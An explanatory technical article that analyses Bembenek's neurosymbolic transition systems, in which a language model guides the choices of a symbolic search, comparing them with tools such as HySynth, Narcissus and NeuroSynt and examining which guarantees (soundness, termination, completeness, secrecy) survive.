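In the 2025 definition, infer reads only the intuition, so the intuition has to contain all the information the model needs. The 2026 definition also lets infer read the symbolic state, and adds the reason for each choice to the record.

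The model may still output an action that the rules do not allow. In that case step(s, a) is empty and the definition permits no step, which keeps the result sound but leaves the system stuck. An implementation therefore needs a fallback. In the worked example that follows, the program picks a random legal action if it cannot find a valid one in the model's reply.

### Finding an operator

Bembenek demonstrates the method on the operator-guessing problem, with the same points (2, 2, 4), (3, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 8). In the purely symbolic solver, the guesser picks an untried operator at random. The checker then picks untested points at random, one at a time, and returns "false" at the first failure or "true" if every point passes.

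To make the solver neurosymbolic, Bembenek keeps this structure and adds a log that begins with a description of the task. The guesser and the checker add a line to the log whenever they do something. He also replaces each random choice with a call to a language model, which receives the whole log and the available options and returns a choice with a reason.

He illustrates a run as follows:

| Action | Symbolic data afterwards | Added to the log |
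|---|---|---|
| Start | Untried operators: +, −, ×, / | A description of the task |
| Guesser picks + | Untried operators: −, ×, / | The choice of +, because it is common |
| Checker picks (2, 4, 8) | Untested points: (2, 2, 4), (3, 1, 3) | The choice of point, because it is the most informative |
| Checker tests 2 + 4 = 8 | Checker returns "false" | The failure: 2 + 4 is not 8 |
| Guesser picks × | Untried operators: −, / | The choice of ×, because 2 × 4 is 8 |
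| Checker picks and tests (2, 4, 8) | Untested points: (2, 2, 4), (3, 1, 3) | The choice, because this point failed last time, and the pass |
| Checker picks and tests (3, 1, 3) | Untested points: (2, 2, 4) | The choice, for no particular reason, and the pass |
| Checker picks and tests (2, 2, 4) | Checker returns "true" | The choice of the final point, the pass, and the success of all three points |

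After addition fails, the checker returns only the word "false". The guesser's code never receives the counterexample (2, 4, 8), which is recorded only in the log, so its set of untried operators would be the same if addition had failed on (3, 1, 3). When the guesser next has to choose an operator, the program sends the model the log and the remaining options, −, × and /. The model can then use the fact that 2 and 4 should make 8, which only multiplication achieves.

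The checker's choice of point also matters. If it had started with (3, 1, 3), addition would still have failed, but multiplication and division would both have fitted the log, since 3 × 1 and 3 / 1 both equal 3. With (2, 2, 4), addition would have passed, and the checker would have needed another point to rule it out. A checker that uses intuition to find a revealing counterexample, as Bembenek proposes, can therefore prevent a wrong guess.

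Even if the model's advice is always bad, it does the solver little harm. The guesser still tries at most four operators, and the checker tests each on at most three points, so there are at most 16 model calls.

However, the example answers only part of the objection about ignored counterexamples. The guesser cannot repeat addition, because addition is no longer in its set. But the set still contains subtraction and division, both of which (2, 4, 8) rules out. If the model ignores the counterexample in the log and picks subtraction, the guesser will accept it. Bembenek envisages a guesser whose every guess agrees with the counterexamples so far. To guarantee this, the programmer would have to give the symbolic guesser the failed points and have it remove every operator that does not fit them.

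The neural network also writes only part of the "neural context". The log has fifteen lines after the task description, and ordinary Python code writes nine of them in full. The other six combine a fixed sentence with the model's reason for a choice. One of those reasons is for choosing the last remaining point, when the model had no alternative.

### Guessing a whole derivation

Calling a model at every choice point would be very slow in a search with millions of them. Bembenek therefore sketches a logic programming language in which the model makes one large guess and the search uses it for many steps. The programmer writes rules and a query, which run on an abstract machine, a simplified description of a computer like the one that underlies many versions of Prolog.

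For the operator problem, the 2026 slides give such a program, with three operators instead of four. Three facts list plus, minus and mult as candidates, and three rules define what it means for each to fit a point. The query asks for a candidate that fits (2, 2, 4), (3, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 8). A run would go like this:

1. The runtime sends the program and its context to the model, which guesses a solution and a complete derivation of it. Suppose it guesses plus. Its derivation claims that plus is a candidate and that it fits each of the three points.
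2. The machine searches for a derivation by applying the rules, and tries the steps in the model's guess first. It confirms that plus is a candidate and that 2 + 2 is 4. Each new conclusion goes into the intuition.
3. The machine fails to derive that plus fits (3, 1, 3), because 3 + 1 is 4. This refutes a step in the guess.
4. The runtime adds the contradiction to the intuition and has the model revise its solution and derivation. The model now guesses mult.
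5. The search shifts towards the new guess, derives all its steps and returns mult.

The model's guess only changes the order of the search. If the underlying search is fair, the machine will eventually try every finite derivation, including those the model never predicted. The argument that this preserves the properties of the symbolic search depends on the bias never excluding a rule entirely.

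The same method covers program synthesis, the task of writing a program that meets a specification. Under one rule, X is a solution if X is a term and passes verification. Other rules define a term as a variable, a constant, or an operator applied to two terms. Run without a model, these rules generate every program in the language, in an order unrelated to the specification. If a model guesses that the solution is x + 1, the derivation of that program applies the operator rule, then the variable rule to x and the constant rule to 1. The search builds that program first and tries to verify it. If verification fails, the conflict goes into the intuition and the model guesses again. To convert an existing guess-and-check tool, a developer would replace the model's free choice of solutions with rules that define every candidate. Bembenek admits that rewriting code as a logic program is a hassle.

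A wrong guess can also be slow to refute. The machine prompts the model again only after it has established that some step in the guess has no derivation. In the operator problem, a single addition is enough to show this, but in a logic with circular rules, the search for a derivation that doesn't exist may run forever, and the machine would never prompt the model to correct its guess. A fair search would still make progress elsewhere, but without new guidance from the model. A practical version would probably also need to prompt the model after a time limit.

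Several systems use a model's predictions to bias a symbolic search. Bembenek names a 2024 tool by Yixuan Li, Julian Parsert and Elizabeth Polgreen as the closest precedent. The tool uses a language model to adjust the probabilities that guide a search for programs, then feeds the search results back to the model. It did better than purely neural or purely symbolic methods.

A more recent system tests the bias without the later revisions. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, search for programs in small specialised languages that models know badly. Their system samples a handful of programs from a language model, repairs the parts that break the language's grammar, and then never calls the model again. At each open position in a partial program, it scores every grammar rule r by

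score(r) = context(r) + reuse(r) + size(r) + 1.

Among the model's programs that have the same structure around the open position, the context term is the share that use rule r there. If four programs match and three of them use r, the term is 3/4. The reuse term is the share of all the model's programs that contain r anywhere. The size term favours programs about as long as the model's.

The constant 1 keeps every rule reachable, so bad guesses from the model can at worst delay finding the right rule. In the version of the search that draws rules at random according to their scores, each of the other terms lies between 0 and 1. A rule the model never used therefore scores at least 1, while a rule with full support scores the maximum of 4.

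On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Narcissus solved 40% of tasks, while the model's own programs solved 13%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the guidance, because on these puzzles Narcissus also uses an existing method for splitting a task into parts. A fairer comparison is with a search that scores each rule by how often it appears anywhere in the model's programs. Narcissus beat this search on all five sets of tasks. Its other search method keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates, so it can lose the solution even though every rule has a positive score, as Hinnerichs and colleagues acknowledge.

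Narcissus is good evidence that a search biased by a model's guesses can find solutions the guesses miss, which is one half of Bembenek's design. It provides no evidence for the other half, in which the search updates the intuition as it runs and the model revises its guess.

### What "parallel" means here

Bembenek describes logic and intuition as evolving in parallel, meaning that each step updates both. When the symbolic state changes from s to s′, the intuition changes from i to i′, and both changes form one transition. This doesn't require two processes running at the same time. In the operator example, a single process stops at every choice until the model replies. If a logic engine and a language model worked on the same puzzle on separate processors, they would run concurrently, but no step of one would correspond to a step of the other.

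Paired systems differ less sharply from systems in which the program and the model take turns. Control still passes back and forth between the two, and a record of the calls alone would look like that of any other tool that uses a language model. But in an ordinary guess-and-check loop, the model receives new information only after the checker has finished with a candidate, whereas in a paired system every symbolic step updates the neural context, even when there is nothing to choose. The model also selects among steps that the program offers, and never submits a complete solution for the program to accept or reject.

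A programmer could achieve much of this in a conventional loop by keeping a detailed log and preventing repeated guesses. The operator solver is in effect such a loop. Bembenek claims that a language runtime should do this for any symbolic program, so that developers don't each have to build their own version. As long as the intuition is text, this is better described as a disciplined way to build tools than as a new kind of computation. It would be more distinctive if the intuition were a neural network's internal state, which he suggests for future work.

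A paired model still processes formulas as text and may misinterpret them. With pairing, however, a misinterpretation can affect only which step the system takes, and the rules determine what that step does.

Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, made an earlier argument for parallel reasoning in which the neural part has more power. They distinguish the brain activity that represents a symbol, such as the written numeral 2, from the activity that represents the concept it refers to, and propose that people reason with both at once. Someone who has two marbles and receives three more can recall from memory that 2 + 3 = 5, and can also imagine the two groups together and perceive five marbles. Each path can supply intermediate results to the other, and the faster one can prepare the brain for the answer. If the two disagree, some process might detect the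 conflict and repair it.

In Silver and Mitchell's scheme, concepts and symbols constrain each other. In Bembenek's, a symbolic conclusion stands even when it conflicts with the intuition, and the system has no procedure for resolving the disagreement. This is desirable when the rules are correct, but it is a weakness when they contain a mistake that common sense would catch, such as "every person is a bird".

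Silver and Mitchell offer a hypothesis about brains and a suggestion for AI, but do not test whether parallel reasoning works better. The nearest evidence they cite is about learning. Neural networks trained to identify each handwritten digit as well as calculate with it became better at arithmetic than networks trained only on the calculation.

### Tests and implementations so far

Bembenek's 2025 paper reports one small test of an idea behind the design. He wrote a logic program that encoded a type system, the rules for working out what kind of value each expression in a program has. The rules left real choices open at some points, and ChatGPT produced successful derivations. The test did not run a neurosymbolic transition system, and the paper gives no number of attempts, failure rate or comparison with another method. The test therefore supports only the assumption that a language model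 can guess a complete derivation, which now looks safe given how reliably current models write formal proofs. It is still unknown whether a model guesses better with a step-by-step record of the search than with a checker's ordinary error messages.

Bembenek presented the proposal in a fifteen-minute workshop talk in Singapore in October 2025. His June 2026 slides still list practical reasoning tools, a programming language and a version embedded in a neural network as open research questions. In July 2026 he began a three-year fellowship to develop the theory, implement the language and build reasoning systems with it. As of early December 2026, the operator solver was the only published code, and there was no benchmark of the design.

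## Which guarantees survive when a neural network makes the choices

Without a benchmark, the case for the paired design rests mainly on an argument about guarantees. Bembenek argues that a neurosymbolic transition system keeps key properties of the underlying symbolic algorithm, even when the model's advice is bad. Soundness and bounded termination follow directly from the definition. Other guarantees survive only if the programmer takes extra measures, and the log itself can break one of them, secrecy.

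### Deleting the neural half of a run

Take any run of a paired system and list its states in order:

⟨s₀, i₀⟩ ⟹ ⟨s₁, i₁⟩ ⟹ … ⟹ ⟨sₙ, iₙ⟩

The argument has three steps:

1. By definition, the system can move from ⟨s, i⟩ to ⟨s′, i′⟩ only if the rules allow s → s′.
2. If we delete the intuition from every state, we get s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, in which every step is legal. The symbolic system could have made this run by itself.
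3. Anything true of every run of the symbolic system is therefore true of the symbolic half of every paired run.

Deleting one half of each pair is called a projection. The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it would still hold if the choices were random.

Soundness carries over because it holds for every run. The Socrates evaluator can empty its list of goals only by applying rules, so a paired version that empties the list has also found a real proof. Bounded termination carries over too. If every symbolic run stops within k steps, so does every paired run, because a longer paired run would project to a symbolic run of the same length.

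The guarantees that Bembenek lists for the operator solver also hold in every run, so no model can make the solver return a wrong operator, report a false failure, or use more than 4 guesses or 12 point checks.

On the points in the example, the worst possible run is shorter, at 8 checks. The worst choices leave multiplication until last. Addition takes two checks if the checker starts with (2, 2, 4), which addition fits. Subtraction fails on every point, so it takes one check. Division can take two, because it fits (3, 1, 3), and multiplication takes three.

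### Replacing invalid answers

If the neural network outputs an option that the rules do not allow, the paired run gets stuck, even when the symbolic solver alone would have found an answer. The solver's guarantees therefore still hold only if the implementation replaces every invalid output with an allowed option.

Bembenek's example code leaves this job to a function it does not define. According to a comment, readers should assume that the function guesses randomly if it cannot parse the model's reply. But a reply that parses can still be invalid.

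Suppose the model outputs "or", which is a Python operator but not one of the four. The checker inserts it between x and y and evaluates the result in Python. For the first point, this is `2 or 2 == 4`. Python treats any nonzero number as true, so it stops at the first 2 and the point passes. All three points pass because x is never zero, and the solver would return "or" as its solution.

One line in the published code prevents this. After each guess, the guesser removes the chosen operator from its set of options, using a Python command that raises an error if the operator is not in the set. A guess of "or" would therefore crash the program before reaching the checker. If a programmer replaced this command with `discard`, which ignores missing items, the solver would no longer be sound. It would also no longer be guaranteed to terminate, because a model could return "+" forever.

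The simplest safeguard is to check whether each of the model's answers is in the set of options and, if it is not, to pick one that is. The program also needs a time limit on model calls, because a run limited to k steps can still hang if a call never returns.

### Logs and history variables

People who verify programs often add variables that the program does not need, because the extra information makes a proof easier. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding such variables to a specification written in the language TLA+ without changing the behaviours it describes. One kind, the history variable, records what has happened so far. Lamport and Martín Abadi had earlier used history variables in proofs that one specification implements another.

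For example, we could add a counter to the specification of a light switch and increase it by one whenever the light changes. The light never depends on the counter, so if we delete the counter from every run, we get exactly the runs of the original switch.

Bembenek's log would be a history variable if the solver wrote to it but still chose at random. In the paired solver, however, the model reads the log before it chooses. If the model always picks multiplication after addition fails on (2, 4, 8), the runs in which subtraction comes next no longer occur. The log cannot add runs, but it can remove them:

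- With a history variable, the projected runs are the same as the original runs.
- With a log that guides the choices, the projected runs are a subset of the original runs.

When a neural network's choices remove some of the possible runs, any property that held for every run still holds for those that remain. A property that requires a successful run to exist, such as completeness, may fail because that run may be among those removed. A property that compares runs with one another, such as secrecy, may also fail.

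### Completeness depends on the search

A paired system loses completeness if the model alternates forever between the two circular rules about humans and persons, even though rule 12 would finish the proof in one step. Every step is legal, and deleting the log leaves a real run of the symbolic system, but that run never ends.

In a purely symbolic evaluator, completeness comes from the search strategy, so replacing the strategy with a neural network removes any guarantee the strategy provided. Suppose a program has to find a secret number from 1 to 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the secret is higher or lower. If it always guesses the middle of the remaining range, it needs at most 10 guesses. If a neural network chooses the guesses and the rules require only that each one be in the remaining range, the guarantee is at most 1,000 guesses, because each guess rules out at least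 one number.

Bembenek therefore makes fair search a condition of completeness. A search can meet this condition by keeping all unexplored options in a queue and, on every tenth step, exploring the oldest one instead of the model's choice. It then reaches an option with m others ahead of it within 10(m + 1) steps, whatever the model chooses. If the model is always right, this adds about 11% to the number of steps.

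Another method is to convert the model's guesses into numerical weights and explore the options with the lowest weights first. Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) used it in *HYSYNTH* to synthesize programs from examples of inputs and outputs. They knew of only one other tool that guided such a search with a pretrained language model, which Li, Parsert and Polgreen developed at the same time. That tool fills in programs from the top down and takes logical formulas as specifications, while HySynth builds large programs from smaller ones.

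HySynth samples 100 programs from GPT-4o and counts how often they use each rule r of the programming language's grammar. It then estimates

p(r) = (count(r) + α) / (total count + α × number of rules)

where α is usually 1. The cost of a rule is −log p(r), rounded up, and the cost of a program is the sum of the costs of its rules. The search tries programs in order of cost. Because α is positive, even a rule that the model never used has a finite cost, so the search will eventually reach every program.

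This guidance helped even when the model could not solve the task itself. HySynth solved 58% of 299 tasks, compared with 40% for the same search without guidance and 2% for the model's own programs. GPT-4o solved none of the 70 text-manipulation tasks, but the search solved five times as many of them with its guesses as without.

The search can still take a long time to find a solution. Suppose a grammar has 20 rules and the model's programs contain 1,000 rule uses, none of them the rule we need. That rule has a probability of 1/1,020 and, using base-2 logarithms, a cost of 10. Its cost would be 5 if all rules were equally likely. If a solution uses the rule twice, those uses add 20 to its cost instead of 10, and the search must first go through all the lower-cost programs, whose number grows exponentially with cost. Barke and colleagues acknowledge that guidance favouring irrelevant operations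 can make the search slower than having no guidance.

Hinnerichs and colleagues tested guidance based only on rule frequencies, in the style of HySynth, on 587 tasks that manipulate strings of bits. The model's own programs solved about 1% of the tasks they were collected for. A search without guidance solved 300 tasks, while two searches guided by rule frequencies solved 102 and 57. Narcissus, which also scores rules by their context and adds 1 to every score, solved 350.

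Hinnerichs and colleagues attribute the collapse to pruning, because rules missing from the model's programs took too much computation to try. HySynth keeps those rules available, and its larger samples cover most of the grammar. One of the two weak searches also kept only 1,000 candidates, whereas HySynth's queue has no limit. The result is therefore better evidence about the danger of bad guidance under a fixed budget than about HySynth.

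On the 100 ARC puzzles, Narcissus solved 40, the frequency-guided searches solved 10 and 12, and the unguided search solved 4. Good guidance can evidently help a search solve many times more puzzles without removing any of its rules.

The constant in Narcissus's score gives every applicable rule a nonzero chance of being picked, but this is a weaker guarantee than fair search. Suppose 100 rules fit a position. If one that the model never used has the minimum score of 1 and the other 99 have the maximum of 4, a random draw weighted by score picks it with probability 1/397. The probability of picking three such rules in a row is about 1 in 63 million, and the experiments allowed a million programs per task. This is an extreme case, since the other rules would rarely all have the maximum score.

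Hinnerichs and colleagues designed Narcissus never to do worse than unguided search, but the constant does not guarantee this for a limited run. When they removed the method that splits bit-string tasks into parts, the version that keeps a fixed number of candidates solved 26 tasks, while unguided search solved 27. The version that draws rules at random solved about 33.

### Steps and time

Bembenek says a paired system inherits the worst-case complexity of its symbolic algorithm "assuming constant-time LLM calls". The projection argument supports this for the number of steps, but the time each step takes depends partly on the model.

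Even if every model call takes the same time, the calls can make a search far slower. A symbolic search that takes a microsecond per step passes through a million choice points in one second, but with a one-second model call at each, it would take more than eleven days. Equal call times are also unrealistic when the model reads the whole log, because the log grows during the run. Narcissus avoids both problems by making all its calls before the search begins, but the model then receives no information about what the search has found.

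The average number of guesses is not guaranteed either when a neural network makes the choices. A guesser that picks operators at random needs 2.5 guesses on average to find multiplication, since it is equally likely to pick it first, second, third or last. A bad model can pick it last every time, which raises the average to 4, still within the limit.

### Secrets that reach the log

The operator solver's log includes the point on which an operator failed, so the model can see this counterexample even though the symbolic interface doesn't pass it to the guesser. Bembenek presents this as an advantage because the model can use the counterexample without any change to the interface.

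The symbolic interface would still return only pass or fail, but it would no longer keep the points secret from the guesser. That would be a disadvantage if the programmer had hidden them for a reason. They might come from medical records, or be test data meant to show whether a guess works on cases the guesser has not seen.

The guesses can also reveal information about the data to an outsider who never sees the log. After addition fails, a guesser that chooses at random could pick subtraction, multiplication or division, whichever point caused the failure. A model that has read (2, 4, 8) will probably pick multiplication, while one that has read (3, 1, 3) might pick division. An outsider who sees the model pick division can infer that the failed point was probably not (2, 4, 8).

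This is a known problem in program verification. A refinement of a system fixes some of the choices the system leaves open, while staying within its permitted behaviour. A correct refinement can fail to preserve secrecy, a discovery that *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces to 1989. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a program that prints "true" or "false" at random, independently of a secret value, so its output reveals nothing about the secret. A second program that always prints the secret value is a valid refinement of the first, because the first could have produced the same output, yet its output reveals the secret completely.

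*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) has a slightly larger example with one secret bit and one public bit. The original system leaves the secret bit unchanged and may set the public bit to either value. Removing half of its permitted behaviours turns it into a system that copies the secret:

| Secret and public bits at the start | Permitted at the end | Left after the removal |
|---|---|---|
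| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Before the removal, an observer who sees the final public bit learns nothing about the secret bit. Afterwards, the two bits are always equal, so the public bit reveals the secret one. If a paired system recorded the secret bit in its log and a model chose the public bit, the model could cause the same change without taking an illegal step.

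*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this problem under its usual name, the refinement paradox, and notes that refinement generally preserves safety properties but not security properties. This is because no single run can show whether a system keeps a secret. We have to compare what an observer would see in runs with different secrets. Average response time also depends on more than one run, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* cites a 2008 argument that secrecy and average response time both need a richer notion than a property of individual runs.

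One remedy is to refine the system only after removing every free choice whose outcome an observer can see. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* imposes this restriction and cites successful verifications of real systems, such as the operating system kernel seL4, as evidence that it is practical. The restriction suits a paired system less well, because those may be the choices the neural network is there to make.

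A programmer could also keep a separate log for each component, containing only the information that component should have. In the operator example, the guesser's log would then omit (2, 4, 8) and record only that addition had failed. This restores the secrecy of the symbolic interface but removes the information that made the model's second guess so good.

### The same guarantees without a shared state

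Systems that take turns can also prevent bad advice from changing the answer. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, built a prover for syllogisms, which are arguments made from statements such as "all a are b" and "some a are not b". Each problem has a knowledge base of about 40 statements and a hypothesis to prove. Two language models give advice before the search starts, and the system then works as follows:

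1. The first model selects the statements that it predicts the proof will need. The prover searches for a proof from these alone.
2. The second model suggests a formula for a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the hypothesis is false and derives both the formula and its negation. The prover tries this suggestion first but keeps all the alternatives in its list.
3. If the prover finds no proof from the selected statements, it starts again with the whole knowledge base.

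The underlying prover is sound and complete and always terminates. The hybrid is also complete, because its final search does not depend on the first model's selection. The symbolic prover alone needed about 500,000 steps for a typical proof, and the models' advice reduced this to about 250. Even the least helpful models, which had never seen short chains of statements in training, reduced it to about 1,300.

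All the hypotheses in this comparison were provable. When a hypothesis has no proof, the hybrid must still search the whole knowledge base after failing to find a proof with the selected statements. The reported saving therefore applies only to successful proofs.

This prover's soundness also depends on checking the model's answers. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues describe the selected statements as a subset of the knowledge base, but their printed algorithm passes the model's output to the prover without enforcing this. Depending on the experiment, 65% to 82% of the selections that lacked a necessary statement also contained at least one statement that was not in the knowledge base. If the model returned the hypothesis itself, the prover would accept it as a premise and "prove" it in one step. An implementation therefore has to delete any statement that is not in the knowledge base before the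 search begins.

The prover gets its guarantees from an ordinary sequential design, which supports an objection to Bembenek's argument. A guess-and-check loop could do the same with two additions. The first is a filter that rejects any candidate that the system has already tried or that a known counterexample rules out. The second is a symbolic enumerator that submits the next candidate on its list after, say, five bad replies in a row. With four operators, the loop would finish after at most four candidates and twenty model calls.

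This fallback is not enough when there are infinitely many candidates. A model could propose a different wrong program every time, and each could pass the filter, so the enumerator would never run. The enumerator needs a regular turn, just as the oldest option in the queue does. With that change, the loop will find any solution the enumerator can generate, provided that each check terminates.

The enumerator is also useful in practice. On 160 puzzles from a subset of ARC, Hinnerichs and colleagues returned each failed program to the model with an error report, for up to three rounds. This solved 8 puzzles, one more than the model's first attempts had solved. A symbolic search guided by the same model's programs solved about 21.

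Bembenek replies to the objection by saying that the guesser in his design is no longer purely neural because it is "backed by symbolic computation". A sequential loop with a filter and an enumerator also fits this description, because symbolic code decides which candidates the system may try and ensures that it eventually tries them all, while the model influences the order. On this view, the improved loop includes the essential part of his proposal.

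That classification is reasonable, but it implies that the guarantees come from symbolic control over the choices, not from the shared log or from updating the intuition at every step. HySynth and the syllogistic prover have such control without a running log, and in the operator solver the log weakens secrecy. Updating the intuition at every step is therefore worthwhile only if it produces better guidance, which nobody has yet measured.

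The missing check in the syllogistic algorithm and the accidental check in the operator solver support Bembenek's case for a common runtime. Without a common runtime, each tool's developer has to implement the filter, the fallback and the fair search correctly.

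## How outputs are combined during a run and summarised at its end

A common runtime would also need rules for combining the outputs of the symbolic evaluator and the neural network. If their answers differ, the runtime has to decide which to return, and the rule it uses affects whether the result is correct. It also has to keep a record during the run and may have to summarise it at the end. How it does this affects what information the model has for its next choice and what a reader can learn afterwards.

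### Competing answers

In a neurosymbolic transition system as Bembenek defines it, the symbolic result always takes precedence. The system therefore returns nothing if the symbolic search runs out of time, even when the log contains a correct answer.

A portfolio solver instead runs several methods on the same problem and accepts an answer from any of them. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroSynt*, describe one for reactive synthesis, the task of building a circuit from a description of how it should behave. A typical example is an arbiter for two processes that share a resource. It must eventually grant every request, and must never grant both processes access at once. NeuroSynt works as follows:

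1. A small neural network reads the specification and proposes one or more circuits.
2. A model checker, which tests whether a circuit meets the specification in every possible run, accepts or rejects each proposal.
3. Meanwhile, a symbolic solver works on the same specification.
4. NeuroSynt returns the first solution or, if the user prefers, waits for both solvers and reports everything they found.

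This is practical because checking a circuit is much easier than constructing one. The network alone solved 374 of 1,075 specifications from a 2022 competition. Combined with Strix, the best symbolic solver at the time, it solved 31 more than Strix alone did with an hour per specification. All the symbolic tools together solved 945, and the network added 20 to that. At least 18 of the 20 were variants of an arbiter that also had to make two grants at once, which is impossible. The right answer for these is a proof that no circuit exists, which the model checker can also verify. The network therefore solved problems that the existing tools could not, but only in a narrow family.

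On problems that both solved, the network's circuits had 54.9% fewer latches (one-bit storage components) than Strix's. Correct answers can therefore differ a lot in quality, so a system that returns the first one may return a much worse circuit than the other solver would have produced. The network took 8.6 seconds on average, including checking, and Strix took 33.4. But Strix's times varied so widely that it was probably much faster than its average on most problems. Where it finished first, the user would tend to get the larger circuit. A user who wants a small circuit would do better to wait for both and keep the smaller.

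NeuroSynt checks the network's circuits but not the symbolic solver's. If the model checker accepts a circuit and the symbolic solver reports that none exists, at least one of the two programs has a bug, but a user who sees only the first answer won't find out. Cosler and colleagues note that a developer can also connect the model checker to a symbolic solver.

Many tasks have no checker that could settle the matter. Kiruluta (2025), in *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents*, leaves conflicts to an orchestrator, a program that controls the other components. In a medical application, a decision tree applies explicit thresholds to a patient's data and returns a classification, along with the tests that led to it. A language model interprets the same patient's record. The orchestrator then updates a shared "belief state" c, which informs later calls:

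c = Ψ(x, y_tree, y_llm, z)

Here x is the structured input, y_tree and y_llm are the two answers, and z is the output of any external tools.

It is unclear how the orchestrator, Ψ, handles a conflict, because Kiruluta describes it in three incompatible ways: as a set of fixed priority rules, as a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and as a linear combination of the two answers. Suppose the tree puts the risk of a severe infection at 0.9 and the model puts it at 0.3. A rule that gives the tree priority returns 0.9. An equally weighted combination returns 0.6, which neither component produced and which the tree's list of tests no longer explains. Dhanraj and Eliasmith use the same kind of combination inside a network, where they mix activations equally. A trained policy could return either answer, depending on what earned rewards in training.

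The full system scored 85.5% on ProofWriter, a test of logical inference, while the language model alone scored 78.3%. A version that only checked the model's reasoning against symbolic traces afterwards scored 82.6%, so orchestration added about 3 points. It added 2 to 3 points on two other benchmarks. Kiruluta does not say which conflict rule produced these scores or how often the tree and the model disagreed, so the results are of little use for choosing a rule.

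A more cautious system abstains when its components disagree. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the symbolic part is wrong 5% of the time and the neural part 10%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right 85.5% of the time, both are wrong 0.5% of the time, and they disagree the remaining 14%. Abstaining when they disagree therefore cuts the error rate among the answers given from the symbolic part's 5% to about 0.6%.

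Components that share a state are unlikely to err independently. If the model writes a false value that the evaluator then uses, the two will probably agree on a wrong answer. Agreement is better evidence of a correct answer when each component has worked from its own copy of the problem rather than from shared state.

The neural part can also abstain by itself. In the logic of *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), a language model judges whether basic statements are true, and it may return a gap instead of a definite value. For example, it gives `Analgesic(ibuprofen)` a definite value but may return a gap for `Monitored(warfarin)`, even if it has the relevant knowledge, because the wording fails to elicit that knowledge. A gap may therefore reflect a badly chosen name in the program, and rewording the formula might fill it.

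### Combining pieces of a log

Bembenek does not require combine to obey any algebraic laws, but two would be useful to anyone building a runtime:

- Associativity: combine(combine(a, b), c) = combine(a, combine(b, c)).
- An identity element e: combine(e, a) = combine(a, e) = a.

Associativity lets the runtime group the pieces in any way. One processor could combine the first 500 steps while another combines the next 500, or the runtime could store a combined block and reuse it. An identity element provides an empty log to start from and lets a step that outputs nothing leave the log unchanged.

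Concatenation satisfies both laws, with the empty text as e. It also loses nothing, as long as something marks where each entry ends. (Without such a marker, "1" followed by "11" is the same text as "11" followed by "1".)

However, concatenation can repeat material. Suppose a search splits into two branches after 100 log entries, and the branches then add 10 and 20 entries. Concatenating their complete logs gives 230 entries, with the first 100 appearing twice. A runtime that merges branches should store the entries they share only once.

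The bigger problem is the cost of reading the log. If each of 1,000 steps adds 20 tokens, the final log has only 20,000 tokens, which a current model can easily read. But if the program calls the model after every step and sends it the whole log each time, the model reads

20 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 20 × 500,500 = 10,010,000 tokens.

The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so it would be about a billion for a run of 10,000 steps. Less computation is needed if the model's software stores its calculations for text it has already processed. This works well with concatenation, because each new log begins with the entire previous log.

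A language model can instead summarise the log as it grows. If the system keeps a 500-token summary, each step needs one call to update the summary and another to make a choice, and together these calls process about 1,000 tokens of input. The whole run then uses a million tokens, a tenth of the earlier total. Sending the full log at every tenth step uses about as many tokens and loses no information, but the model then guides only a tenth of the choices.

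Summarising loses detail, and which details it loses can depend on the grouping. Take three log entries from a run of the operator solver:

- a: "Call the point (2, 4, 8) P."
- b: "Subtraction fails on (3, 1, 3)."
- c: "Addition fails on P."

If the system summarises a and b first, the model may drop the definition of P, since nothing has used it yet. Entry c then refers to an unknown point, and the counterexample is lost. If the system summarises b and c first, P is still in the text when a is added, so the model is more likely to keep the definition. Summarising is therefore not associative. A language model may also produce different summaries of the same text, so the result can vary even when the grouping is fixed.

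A runtime could avoid much of this by storing the complete log and sending the model only a summary or a selection. Bembenek's definition uses a single piece of intuition as both the record and the model's input, but he allows it to be any kind of data, so it could contain both the full log and the shortened version.

### Two derivations of the same fact

Even a lossless log can leave out how the facts support one another. Suppose we add "every philosopher is mortal" (rule 13) and "Socrates is a philosopher" (rule 14) to the Socrates example. The evaluator can now derive that Socrates is mortal either from rules 1, 6 and 12 or from rules 13 and 14. A log that only lists all five rules does not show whether the conclusion needs them all, so if we later withdraw rule 12, we cannot tell from the log whether the conclusion still holds.

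To record this, we need one operation for facts used jointly and another for alternatives. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed this idea for databases, where provenance means a record of how an answer came from the stored data. Each stored fact gets a tag. Multiplication combines the tags of facts used together, and addition combines alternative derivations. With a tag for each rule, the conclusion about Socrates has the tag

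r₁ · r₆ · r₁₂ + r₁₃ · r₁₄.

*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) uses the tag 0 for absent data and 1 for data that is always available. To withdraw rule 12, we set r₁₂ to 0. The first product becomes 0, but r₁₃ · r₁₄ remains, so we can still derive that Socrates is mortal.

Tags of this kind form a commutative semiring. Addition and multiplication are both associative and commutative, with identities 0 and 1 respectively. Multiplying by 0 gives 0, and multiplication distributes over addition, so a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c. Green and colleagues prove that the standard identities for rearranging a database query hold for tagged data exactly when the tags obey these laws. A database can then reorganise a query to run faster without changing the tags of its answers.

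In one of their examples, stored facts have the tags r and s, and two answers have the tags 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. A list of contributing facts would be the same for both answers, r and s. But if s turns out to be false, the first tag becomes 2r² and the second becomes 0, so only the first answer survives. The term 2r² means that there are two derivations that each use r twice, and 2s² means the same for s.

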